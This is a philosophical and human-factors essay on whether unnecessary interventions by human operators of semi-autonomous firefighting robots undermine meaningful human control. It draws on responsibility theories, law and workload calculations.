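where *Y* is the automation's classification and *Z* is what the system finally does. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for something certain. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once one knows what the automation chose. In the model, this remaining uncertainty can come only from the human, so the ratio is the human's share. It is 0 if the automation's choice settles everything, and 1 if the final action doesn't depend on the automation at all.

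We can apply the formula to a firefighting robot that chooses 1,000 times between searching and fighting the fire. Suppose that each option is right half of the time and that the robot chooses wrongly in 100 cases, equally often in either direction. For this example, every intervention reverses the robot's choice, and an intervention is needed if the choice was wrong. An operator who reverses choices at random with probability *r* then has a score of

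Resp = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂ (1 − *r*)

These are the results for five operators, using expected numbers for the random ones:

| Operator | Hits | False alarms | Right final choices | Resp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Reverses every wrong choice and no others | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.47 |
| Reverses 10% of choices at random | 10 | 90 | 820 | 0.47 |
| Reverses half of the choices at random | 50 | 450 | 500 | 1 |
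| Reverses every choice | 100 | 900 | 100 | 0 |

The perfect operator has the same score as someone who intervenes at random in 10% of cases, and a much lower score than someone who tosses a coin. Entropy depends on how often the final choice differs from the robot's, but not on why it differs. (The operator who reverses everything scores 0 because the robot's choice still determines what happens, only the other way round.)

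So causal responsibility, as the formula measures it, can be complete even when the operator lacks understanding. Douer and Meyer could reply that this use of their model is unfair, because their scores for weapons assume a rational human who knows the automation's general capabilities, which rules out tossing a coin. But they also suggest estimating the probabilities for real systems by observing them over time. A brigade that did this would get the same score, 0.47, for two very different operators and couldn't tell from the score which one it had.

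The score would also be a bad target. If the robot improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, the perfect operator's score falls from 0.47 to 0.08. In this example, the operator could raise it again only by reversing choices that were right. The low score fits one of Douer and Meyer's conclusions, that humans often contribute little to the outcome even when they have major functions. But a brigade that rewarded operators for a high score would encourage them to raise false alarms.

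An operator can also understand a decision without being causally responsible for it. In the burning office building, the operator took over and ordered the robot to do what it had already chosen to do. Someone who did this every time, after carefully studying the images, would make every decision knowingly but have a score of 0, because the robot's choice would still predict the final action perfectly.

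Douer and Meyer discuss an older measure that gives the opposite answer. Under this measure, a person's causal responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the person's action decisive. The operator's order in the office building was already decisive, because an order to search would have made the robot search, so *N* is 0 and the responsibility is 1. Douer and Meyer reject this measure for their purpose because it applies to one known past event, while designers need an average over many uncertain ones.

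The older measure also assigns full responsibility to an operator who watches the robot fight the fire and lets it continue, since stopping it would have changed what happened. The false alarm doesn't increase that responsibility. In the weapon model too, the score is the same whether the human approves an attack by pressing a button or by doing nothing. On either view, operators who can intervene are causally responsible even if they don't, so they don't need to make unnecessary interventions to stay responsible.

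### Blame without control

An intervention can also make an operator look more responsible than they were. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, called an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little real control over it, and this protects the system and its makers.

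TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), an interview with two of the university's professors, describes a fatal crash in Florida. Jeremy Banner had switched on his Tesla's autopilot 10 seconds before a truck turned onto the road in front of him. The car drove under the trailer, killing him. Manufacturers of such cars say the driver is always responsible, but David Abbink, one of the professors, argues that in many of these accidents the driver can't realistically intervene in time. He also mentions simulation studies in which people blamed the driver even when they knew the driver couldn't reasonably be held responsible.

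An operator's intervention does not by itself show that they are responsible for the outcome. Suppose a robot is crossing a damaged floor along a safe route. The operator sees dust, takes over unnecessarily and stops the robot, and the floor gives way under it. An investigator who sees from the record that the operator was in command at the time may well blame them. But if nobody had told the operator that the robot could measure the strength of the floor and that stopping was more dangerous than moving, the operator was in command but lacked the understanding that tracing requires. Part of the responsibility would lie with whoever trained them or designed the display.

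An operator who takes over without need shows that they had the authority and the time to intervene on that occasion. In this respect, a false alarm is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, where drivers can't control the car because they have no time to react. But harmless moments are often the easiest ones in which to take over, so a false alarm doesn't show that the operator could intervene in an emergency. A driver who has grabbed the wheel 50 times on an empty road still can't do much about a truck that appears without warning.

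It doesn't help much if the operator accepts the blame, either. The drivers in the simulator felt responsible because someone had told them they were, and George and colleagues worry that people may accept responsibility in this way even when the system's limitations prevent them from fulfilling it. The operator on the damaged floor might sincerely say afterwards that it was all their fault. To check this, the brigade would have to find out what the operator knew about the floor and the robot before taking over.

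## Whether control requires holding back when there is no reason to intervene

So far, false alarms have seemed to threaten control mainly when they come from a lack of awareness or understanding. But one can also argue that a false alarm is itself a failure of control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain the tracking condition with a mercury thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature, and it shouldn't move when only the humidity changes. A thermometer stuck at 40 degrees is right when the temperature happens to be 40 degrees, but it doesn't track the temperature.

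An operator who takes over every decision is like a thermometer stuck at one reading. The operator intervenes whenever there is a reason to, but would have intervened anyway. If control means responding to reasons, it seems to require both intervening when there is a reason and holding back when there is none, and this operator does only the first.

### Where the requirement to hold back comes from

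In his theory of knowledge, Robert Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts in two ways:

- If the belief were false, the person would not hold it.
- If the belief were true, the person would hold it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with someone watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. While the viewer is away making coffee, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play resumes and Federer does win. The viewer had a true belief and good grounds for it, but didn't know who had won, because they would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

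We can put interventions in the place of beliefs:

- If no intervention were needed, the operator would not intervene.
- If an intervention were needed, the operator would intervene.

A false alarm violates the requirement to hold back, and a miss violates the requirement to intervene. An operator who always intervenes is like the tennis fan, who gets the right answer in the cases that matter but would have given it anyway. An operator's false alarm rate and hit rate measure only roughly how well they meet the two requirements, because Nozick's conditions are about what would happen if the situation were different, and past cases may not include the situations that would reveal a weakness.

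Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility also covers both acting and refraining. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise it, a responsible person's decision process can recognise strong reasons to do something or not to do it, and can bring the person to act accordingly, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An operator who freezes in an emergency resembles someone with agoraphobia who fails to go out despite a strong reason to go. One who can't stop intervening unnecessarily resembles someone with an irresistible addiction, an example Veluwenkamp discusses, who takes the drug despite a strong reason to stop.

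This supports a weaker conclusion than Nozick's conditions do, because having no reason to intervene is different from having a strong reason not to. In the burning office building, the operator had no reason to take over, but if nothing else needed their attention, they may have had no strong reason to refrain either. They should still have held back by the standard adapted from Nozick, but the intervention reveals no defect by Fischer and Ravizza's. Taking over would reveal a defect if the robot were carrying someone out through thick smoke and the operator knew that any pause would endanger that person but still couldn't resist.

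Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine the two theories. They want the system's behaviour to vary with a person's moral reasons for acting or not acting, and they count the human operators as part of the system. They also apply both of Nozick's conditions to a method a soldier might use to check for children at a target. The method should indicate children if there are any, and should not indicate them if there are none. The case against false alarms uses these premises, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't discuss operators who intervene too often. They also accept that someone may have to set a "reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system must respond.

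### Whether the operator or the whole system has to respond

Defenders of the relaxed view can reply that tracking is a condition on the whole system, not on one person's accuracy. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that in this theory the "system" includes more than the machine. For an automated car, it also includes the car's operators, the surrounding traffic, and the relevant social and legal rules. Perhaps such a system can respond to reasons even if the operator's interventions don't.

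Suppose that a robot has detected no victims and is about to fight the fire. The building may be empty, or the robot may have overlooked someone. Four operators deal with this differently:

| Operator | If there is an overlooked victim | If the building is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Selective** | Takes over and orders a search | Lets the robot fight the fire |
| **Thorough** | Takes over, studies the images and orders a search | Takes over, studies the images and orders the robot to fight the fire |
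| **Reflexive** | Takes over and orders a search | Takes over and orders a search |
| **Passive** | Lets the robot fight the fire | Lets the robot fight the fire |

The thorough operator raises a false alarm in every empty building. Yet the robot still searches if there is a victim and fights the fire if there isn't, just as it does under the selective operator. If tracking concerns what the robot finally does, both systems satisfy it equally well. Under the reflexive operator, the robot searches whether or not anyone is inside. The reflexive operator's false alarms do interfere with tracking, because they change what the robot does when there is no reason to change it.

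This reply works well for the operator in the burning office building, who ordered the robot to do what it was about to do anyway. It is weaker if the division of labour is also part of what the system does. People introduced variable autonomy because they had reasons to leave some decisions to the robot, such as sparing the operator unnecessary work, and the thorough operator ignores those reasons every time. Whether that counts against tracking depends on whether those reasons are among the relevant moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this open, noting that people can agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular system satisfies it, because they disagree about which norms the system should follow.

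If tracking is a condition on the whole system, designers can also make up for an operator's weaknesses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an automated car that cannot interact safely with cyclists and pedestrians. It might still be under meaningful human control if it had separate lanes and never met any. Similarly, a brigade could have the robot ask for confirmation when an operator orders a search of a building that two crews have already checked. The reflexive operator might then cancel the order, and the system would respond to the facts better than the operator does. (The confirmation would also delay a search for a victim whom both crews had missed.)

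### Errors by people who are in control

Another reply is that people can make mistakes while they are in control. Fischer and Ravizza focus on the capacities of the process that leads to a decision. Someone who hears a neighbour call for help and stays in bed out of laziness has ignored a strong reason. We blame them because they could have responded to it, but we excuse the person with agoraphobia. By the same reasoning, a careless false alarm doesn't show that the operator lacked control. It may even be a reason to blame the operator, which would make no sense if they had no control.

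Veluwenkamp says that Fischer and Ravizza require a process that recognises the relevant reasons in many circumstances and leads the person to act on them in some. This standard for responding to reasons is not very demanding. Suppose the reflexive operator would have held back if a colleague had called out that the robot was propping up a beam above a trapped firefighter. The operator can then respond to a strong reason for leaving the robot alone, and may never have been given one. An operator who would have taken over despite the shout has a much weaker claim to meet the standard. We can't tell from a record of 1,000 interventions in 1,000 decisions which of the two operators made them.

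An operator may also have chosen to intervene every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. The person chose to rely on the coin knowing that it doesn't respond to reasons, so they can't blame it for the result. Similarly, an operator who adopts a policy of taking over every decision is responsible for that policy, even if none of the individual interventions responds to the fire. This seems right about blame, but the coin-tosser still seems to have rather little control over the outcome, because being responsible for choosing a bad method doesn't make the method any better.

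It also seems too strict to count a false alarm as a failure when the operator had good evidence of a problem. The operator who stopped the robot because of a faulty explosion sensor would have intervened whether or not there was a real risk, and so fails the test adapted from Nozick. But ignoring the reading would have been reckless. A more reasonable standard is that operators should respond to the evidence they have, as this one did.

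This defence conflicts somewhat with the reply about the whole system. The sensor is part of the system, so if the system has to respond to the facts, a false sensor reading is a failure of the system, however sensibly the operator acted. The thorough operator who takes over needlessly and then makes the right choice does well if we judge the system, but less well if we judge their response to evidence. The operator with the faulty sensor does well only if we judge the operator. Someone who thinks false alarms never matter would have to switch between the two standards from case to case.

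Sometimes the reasons don't settle what to do. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and argues that theories of meaningful human control have neglected it. Suppose two people in separate rooms are equally badly hurt and equally easy to reach. The robot has wrongly kept the decision and is heading for the room on the left, and the operator takes over and sends it to the right. This intervention is a hit by the 2024 definition because people's lives depend on the decision. But going left would have been just as good, so the intervention corrected nothing, and neither choice can show that the system responds better to the reasons for choosing a room. If the intervention improved control, that must be because there was a reason for a person to make the choice, and no such reason applies to the choice between two equally safe corridors.

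### Veluwenkamp's case for tracing alone

These replies all assume that tracking matters for responsibility, but they differ on what tracking requires. Veluwenkamp questions whether tracking determines responsibility.

Veluwenkamp begins by distinguishing two senses of "reason". A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition has to concern normative reasons. People with irresistible addictions act on motives all the time, but they lack the ability to act on the facts that count in favour of stopping.

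Many false alarms look like Alida's umbrella. The operator believes that the robot is about to drive past a victim, wants to prevent this, and takes over, but there is no victim. If the robot had a way of tracking the operator's motives, it would obey and search the room. If it tracked the facts, it would carry on. So on Veluwenkamp's reading, a robot that gives way to every intervention may satisfy the tracking condition less well than one that questions some of them. (Not every mistaken intervention is like this. The faulty sensor really did indicate a danger, and one could argue that its reading was a fact that counted in favour of stopping.)

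The main argument of his paper is about who is responsible:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. According to its proponents, the tracking condition plays an important role in this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.
4. Therefore this account of meaningful human control is incompatible with the view that all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

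A reason is agent-neutral if it applies to everyone in the same way. Classical utilitarians, who think we should always do what produces the most happiness, believe that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On their view, the reason to rescue a victim is the good the rescue would do, which is equally a reason for the operator, the robot's designer and the fire chief. If the robot responds to that reason, its response doesn't show which of them is responsible. It could if some reasons were agent-relative, meaning that they belonged to a particular person, as the reason to keep a promise belongs to the person who made it.

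Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. The first is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but he thinks this has a drawback, since many moral theories say that they are. The second is to let the system track motives, which do belong to particular people, but then the account loses the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. The third, which he considers the most plausible, is to give up the idea that tracking helps to determine who is responsible. The system should still track the relevant reasons and facts, but tracing is "the sole determinant of responsibility".

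If he is right, a false alarm affects responsibility only through what the operator understands. The thorough operator is fully responsible, provided they know what the robot can do and what others may blame them for. The reflexive operator may be fully responsible too. Sending the robot to search an empty building while the fire spreads is a failure of tracking, and so a defect in the system, but it is clear who gave the order. This is close to the expert's comment that false alarms are unimportant as long as operators keep awareness and responsibility. A brigade would then use counts of false alarms mainly to decide which operators to question first.

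The argument is weaker when applied to operators. Veluwenkamp shows only that tracking can't identify the responsible person if *all* reasons are agent-neutral, and an operator's job seems to create reasons that belong to the operator. If the brigade has told operators to leave harmless decisions to the robot, and they have agreed, they have a reason to hold back that the designer doesn't have. A utilitarian would reply that keeping such agreements matters only because of its effects, which give everyone the same reasons. But people who think that agreements bind those who make them can keep a role for tracking, and may regard a false alarm as a breach of the operator's agreement.

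### What control is for

Veluwenkamp and the theorists he criticises want control in order to avoid responsibility gaps. Others want it for different purposes, and false alarms are more of a problem for some purposes than others.

In the debate on autonomous weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, identify three roles that a human should keep:

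- As a *fail-safe actor*, the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage.
- As an *accountability attractor*, the human makes it possible to hold someone criminally responsible if the weapon breaks international law.
- As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that a machine does not decide about people's lives, bodies or property.

Accuracy matters for a fail-safe actor. A person who stops every attack, lawful or not, prevents all malfunctions from doing harm, but keeping the weapon switched off would do the same. A safeguard is meant to let people use the weapon, and each false alarm makes it less usable. As with any other safety device, the acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm they do compared with missed malfunctions.

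A false alarm does little damage to accountability and may even help, since there is a record that a person gave the order, and accountability depends on whether it is fair to hold that person responsible. Kozlovski distinguishes being *accountable*, which means that others may appropriately blame or praise you, from being *answerable*, which means that you are in a position to explain or justify what was done. The thorough operator can point to the images and explain the order. An operator who took over out of habit may deserve blame, but can offer no explanation except that they always take over. A brigade that wants someone to explain a decision to the building's owner afterwards would gain very little from such an intervention.

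The role of moral agent raises a different complication, because it includes decisions about property. In the equation that Verhagen and colleagues fitted, the decision about an empty building has very low moral sensitivity. But a fire in an empty office building destroys people's property. If a machine should not make decisions about property, the operator was right to take over, and the intervention was not a false alarm. Amoroso and Tamburrini are writing about war, and one can consistently think that a machine may decide which office furniture to save but not which house to shell. Still, the example shows that the purpose of control affects both what counts as a false alarm and how much a false alarm matters.

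Because the roles make different demands, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject a single standard of control for all weapons and propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part specifies the kind of shared control the law would require. A fire brigade could adopt similar rules. For example, if nobody has confirmed that a building is empty, the operator must approve the choice between searching and firefighting. If everyone is out, the operator may intervene only to protect the robot or the crew. With such rules, operators would know in advance which interventions are unneeded and would have less of an excuse for breaking the rules.

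Human control can also serve purposes that have little to do with the quality of individual interventions. People affected by an automated decision may want to understand and challenge it, and for that they need an explanation and a way to appeal more than an accurate operator. Some organisations mainly want the public to trust them, and a brigade that only wanted to appear in control might welcome a few visible false alarms.

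### Effective oversight

If the main purpose is to reduce risk, the requirements change again. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from this purpose and ask what a person supervising a system needs in order to achieve it. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, and they propose four conditions. A false alarm can be a symptom that some of them are missing:

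| Condition | What the operator needs | A false alarm that suggests it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal power** | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | None, since a successful takeover shows that the operator has some power |
| **Epistemic access** | Sufficient knowledge of the situation, the risks and the ways to reduce them | The operator mistakes a routine manoeuvre for a fault |
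| **Self-control** | The ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through | The operator panics and cannot leave the controls alone |
| **Fitting intentions** | The intention to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to other interests | The operator is bored and takes over to feel useful |

Sterz and colleagues say that operators may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. They also don't have to deliberate for long. Someone who hits the stop button by reflex because a factory robot is about to injure a worker still counts as exercising self-control. An operator could therefore meet all four conditions and still raise many false alarms, especially if problems are rare and a miss would be very harmful.

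But Sterz and colleagues regard some unneeded interventions as failures of oversight. They mention the criticism that people override accurate or fair outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. They also warn that a badly designed job can lead people to override outputs to feel "needed". In another of their examples, someone presses a stop button for fun and halts a whole production line. That person has a real, if unattractive, option, so the intervention demonstrates little beyond causal power.

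According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, but effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. Someone who stops the production line for fun may well know what will happen and be able to refrain, in which case they are morally responsible for the stoppage but ineffective as a supervisor. If meaningful control is whatever keeps people responsible, the unnecessary stoppage doesn't reduce it, but the stoppage is a clear sign of a problem if control is defined as whatever reduces risk.

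This may explain part of the disagreement about false alarms. Someone who wants to know whom to blame need not worry about an operator who knowingly interferes too much, since it is clear who did it, but a fire chief deciding whether to let that operator supervise a robot next week has good reason to worry. The two can agree on every fact about the operator, including the numbers of hits and false alarms, and still disagree about whether the interference reduces control, because they want control for different purposes.

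Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given context, so their conditions don't set a maximum number of false alarms. Of the things their conditions tell us to look for, intentions are the hardest to observe. An operator who takes over to feel useful will probably say they were being careful. Requiring a written justification for every takeover might expose this, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it can also stop people from overriding an output when they should, if they expect to have trouble explaining why.

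### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly required that people be able to intervene, and have said little about how accurately they should do it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks in these areas, which Sterz and colleagues read as setting a minimum level of effectiveness. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the system, override its output, and stop it safely. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but it contains no warning about relying on it too little and sets no required hit rate or false alarm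 rate.

An operator who takes over every decision could have all of these abilities, so unnecessary interventions alone would not show that the provider had broken the rules. But the provider might still fall short of them if its display led competent operators to intervene constantly and this created new dangers, because the oversight would then no longer minimise risk. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

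The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012, and the current version took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive requires designers to make sure that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. This means that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, though they don't have to control it manually. The appropriate level can differ between weapons and missions. The directive also requires adequate training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

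Most of the directive's accuracy requirements apply to the weapon. It must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request further input from the operator. The directive sets no limit on how often an operator may break off lawful attacks without good reason, though an operator who did so might be disciplined on other grounds.

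## How unneeded interventions can cause missed ones

A false alarm that is otherwise harmless can cause a miss, because even an operator who is free to override a robot has limited time to do it. Someone who spends two minutes on a false alarm can't pay much attention to anything else, and may not notice if that robot, or another one they oversee, wrongly keeps a moral decision.

All five experts in the focus group thought that an operator lacks meaningful control when overload makes them miss a needed intervention. So even someone who believes false alarms don't reduce control directly should worry about them if they overload the operator.

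### The time that false alarms take

The hit rates of 90% for operator A and 50% for operator B are based on the assumption that both saw all 1,000 decisions, including the 20 that needed an intervention. Suppose instead that the decisions come from several robots at random times over 100 minutes, and that operators don't see any decision that arrives while they are intervening.

If an intervention takes 30 seconds, A would need 58 minutes for 18 hits and 98 false alarms. But A won't make all 116 interventions, because some of the occasions for them arise while A is busy. We can work out how many decisions A fails to see:

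1. Whenever A is free, the next decision that A would take over arrives after 100/116 minutes on average, or about 52 seconds.
2. A is then busy for 30 seconds.
3. A is therefore busy for 30 seconds out of every 82, or 37% of the time. Since decisions arrive at random, about 37% of them arrive while A is busy.

The general formula is

Share of decisions lost = *a* / (1 + *a*)

where *a* is the total time that the operator's interventions would take if they saw everything, divided by the 100 minutes available. For A, *a* is 0.58, so the effective hit rate is 90% / 1.58, or 57%. B would need only 10 minutes for 20 interventions, so *a* is 0.1 and the effective hit rate is 45%. The table also includes operator C, who takes over every decision they see:

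| Time per intervention | Hit rate of A | Hit rate of B | Hit rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| 30 seconds | 57% | 45% | 17% |
| 1 minute | 42% | 42% | 9% |
| 2 minutes | 27% | 36% | 5% |

A and B do equally well when an intervention takes one minute, and B does better when it takes longer. At two minutes, about 14 of the 20 cases that need an intervention arise while A is busy. A catches about 5 of the 20 and B about 7, even though A is slightly better at recognising a problem. False alarms cause most of A's misses, since A would catch about 13 of the 20 without them. C recognises every problem when free to respond, but catches only one of the 20.

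### What the calculation leaves out

Ten decisions a minute is a lot, even for several robots. At one decision a minute, with interventions that take two minutes, A would catch 73% and B would catch 48%. B would catch more only if interventions took more than ten minutes. An operator with a single slow robot can therefore tolerate many false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that operators can go straight back to monitoring after an intervention. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 articles, cites an estimate that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take control. Returning to a row of camera images is a different task, but it may take a similar time. If it adds 27 seconds to each 30-second intervention, A's hit rate falls to 43% and B's to 42%, so A's advantage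 almost disappears.

*Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of remote robot operators, distinguishes continuous monitoring from management by exception, in which operators respond to alerts. Alerts can wait in a queue until the operator is free, so a busy operator doesn't have to miss those decisions. But A and B are looking for decisions that the robot has wrongly classified as harmless, so it has no reason to send an alert or to wait. To be safe, the robots would have to wait for the operator before every decision. With 30-second interventions, each decision would wait about 21 seconds on average if new ones kept arriving at the same rate. With two-minute interventions, A would have 232 minutes of work to do in 100 minutes, and the queue would keep growing.

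Sometimes an operator can catch up later. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a 60-minute competition run in which one person supervised four robots searching for objects underground. In the last five minutes, the supervisor looked through archived images for missed objects. That works for stationary objects, but a victim may not survive until the operator has time to look.

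Finally, robots in a fire probably run into trouble in bursts. False alarms do less harm than the formula implies if they happen in quiet periods, when the operator has nothing more important to do, but more harm if operators become nervous just when several robots need help. An operator may also abandon a false alarm after noticing a more urgent problem, if the display still shows the other robots.

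### People who supervise several machines

The competition run shows how intervening conflicts with monitoring. The supervisor steered a robot by remote control only nine times, four of them to launch the robots, and otherwise monitored the mission. These interventions were crucial to the result, but each one took attention away from the other robots.

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) measured this conflict by having participants supervise a robot while doing a tracking task. Their average tracking performance was 89% at slow speed and 82% at normal speed, but it was below 75% whenever they interrupted the robot, as the researchers expected. The below-75% figure covers both needed and unneeded interruptions, which presumably distract people equally.

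How many robots one person can manage depends on how much attention each robot requires. A robot's "attention demand" is the share of a person's time spent interacting with it, and "fan-out" is the number of robots the person can handle at once. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't. That is roughly what one would expect if each robot took up 43% of the person's time when it could plan and 60% when it couldn't. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, people supervising drones managed fairly well with three but found it harder with more than six. The number of possible interactions between drones grows much faster than the number of drones.

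An average can make an operator's job look easier than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests with a single robot that one person helping ten robots learn to handle objects would spend between 8.5% and 30.8% of their time on interventions, depending on the objects. The paper warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts come at once or how long robots have to wait. If all of these interventions were needed, and the person also raised false alarms in the same proportion as A, the 30.8% would rise to almost 200% of the person's time.

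Remote driving raises a similar problem. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, repeats a question from earlier research: when someone supervising several vehicles has to take over one, how many extra operators do the others need? An unneeded takeover requires as many extra operators as a needed one.

The closest thing to a test of unneeded interventions is *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010). Participants supervised a network of simulated unmanned vehicles, and an automated planner prompted them at one of three rates to consider a new plan. Operators who ignored the prompts and imposed rapid changes of plan increased their own workload, and the vehicles achieved less. But these operators may have differed from the rest in other ways. Poor performance was also associated with negative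 attitudes towards unmanned aircraft, and participants with video game experience cooperated more with the planner and performed better.

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let 29 operators adjust the interval between prompts. Each operator did three 15-minute sessions, which started with an interval of 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They found the fewest targets, and tracked targets for the least time, when they started at 30 seconds. But they weren't significantly busier in those sessions, and on average they opened the planner about as often as in the others, so a lack of time can't fully explain why they did worse. Perhaps the prompts broke their concentration even when they didn't respond.

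When operators started with an interval of 120 seconds, they tended to shorten it, and Clare and colleagues suggest boredom may be the reason. If bored operators look for something to do, many of their false alarms will come at quiet times and displace very little other work. But a quiet time can end while the operator is still busy with a false alarm.

*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), an earlier paper apparently on the same experiment, reports that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking. Frequent intervention can thus improve one part of a mission while the operator neglects another. But the 2012 experiment counted how often operators replanned, not how many of those replans were needed, so it can't show the effect of false alarms in particular.

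Researchers could test this in a simulated fire with unneeded takeovers at random moments, as in the proposed test of awareness. They would add a second robot that drives past a victim a few seconds after each of those moments. If participants who took over missed more victims than those who kept watching, the takeover would be the likely cause. Varying the length of the takeover would show whether the misses follow the formula.

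### Too little trust

Operators who distrust a reliable robot are likely to raise false alarms even when they aren't bored. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines "intervenability" as the quality of a system that gives people everything they need to intervene successfully. He argues that people who trust a system less than its reliability warrants put unnecessary effort into controlling it, which adds to their workload and makes people and machine perform worse together. Herrmann cites two earlier papers for this claim and offers no data of his own.

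The 16 participants in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (2023) tended to start with little trust in the robot. When the robot took active steps to repair their trust, they sent it significantly fewer commands, and the success rate rose to almost 100%. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) compared a robot that planned around people's trust with one that did not. The trust-aware robot began with low-risk bottles and left a glass until last. People intervened 71% less often when it handled the glass, and not at all when it handled a can.

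The teams with the trust-aware robot also scored more points, which the researchers attribute to the lower rate of intervention. That supports Herrmann's claim about joint performance, although the size of the benefit depends on how interventions affected the score. Neither result shows that people used the time they saved to notice problems elsewhere. If people trusted a robot more than they should, they would make fewer needed interventions as well as fewer unneeded ones.

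Inexperience may have a similar effect to distrust. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot that explored tunnels and got stuck at planned points. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Some early interventions may have been useful, because it can be easier to prevent a robot from getting stuck than to free it. The difference may be less certain than it looks, because the analysis seems to treat each person's four missions as if they came from four different people.

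Jiang and colleagues allowed only one intervention per mission and ended the simulation right after it, so their experiment couldn't show whether early interventions led to later misses. They also mention real search-and-rescue missions in which some interventions helped the robots and others were unneeded or did harm. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), the study of those missions, quotes an operator who always kept one robot near another after earlier errors. The operator admitted that this wasn't necessary but called it "a good peace of mind". It meant that one robot couldn't search elsewhere.

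Herrmann also points out that people sometimes intervene to learn. An industrial plant operator with a spare pump ready might ignore a warning about a pump to find out how reliable the warnings are. Someone new to operating a robot could similarly take over a few harmless decisions and compare their own choices with the robot's. These takeovers are false alarms, but they may save time later if the operator learns when to leave the robot alone.

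### Losing authority after false alarms

An operator with plenty of time may still fail to prevent something if others no longer act on their interventions. A fire crew might take less notice of an operator who keeps ordering unnecessary stops, or engineers might program the robot to question the operator's orders.

This could cancel out the benefit of vigilance. If the robot disregarded half of A's interventions at random, A's hit rate would fall from 90% to 45%, which is lower than B's. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should obey A even though about 85% of A's interventions are unneeded, because even a 9% chance of a problem is enough to justify an intervention.

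Systems that could discount operators in this way are technically feasible. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier system by Lewis and others that inferred people's expertise partly from how often they sent commands, and adjusted the robot's autonomy to support them where they were weak. The same researchers found that novices gave more stop commands than experts. Such a system might therefore classify a cautious operator as a novice and give them less control, though Jiang and colleagues don't report that this happened.

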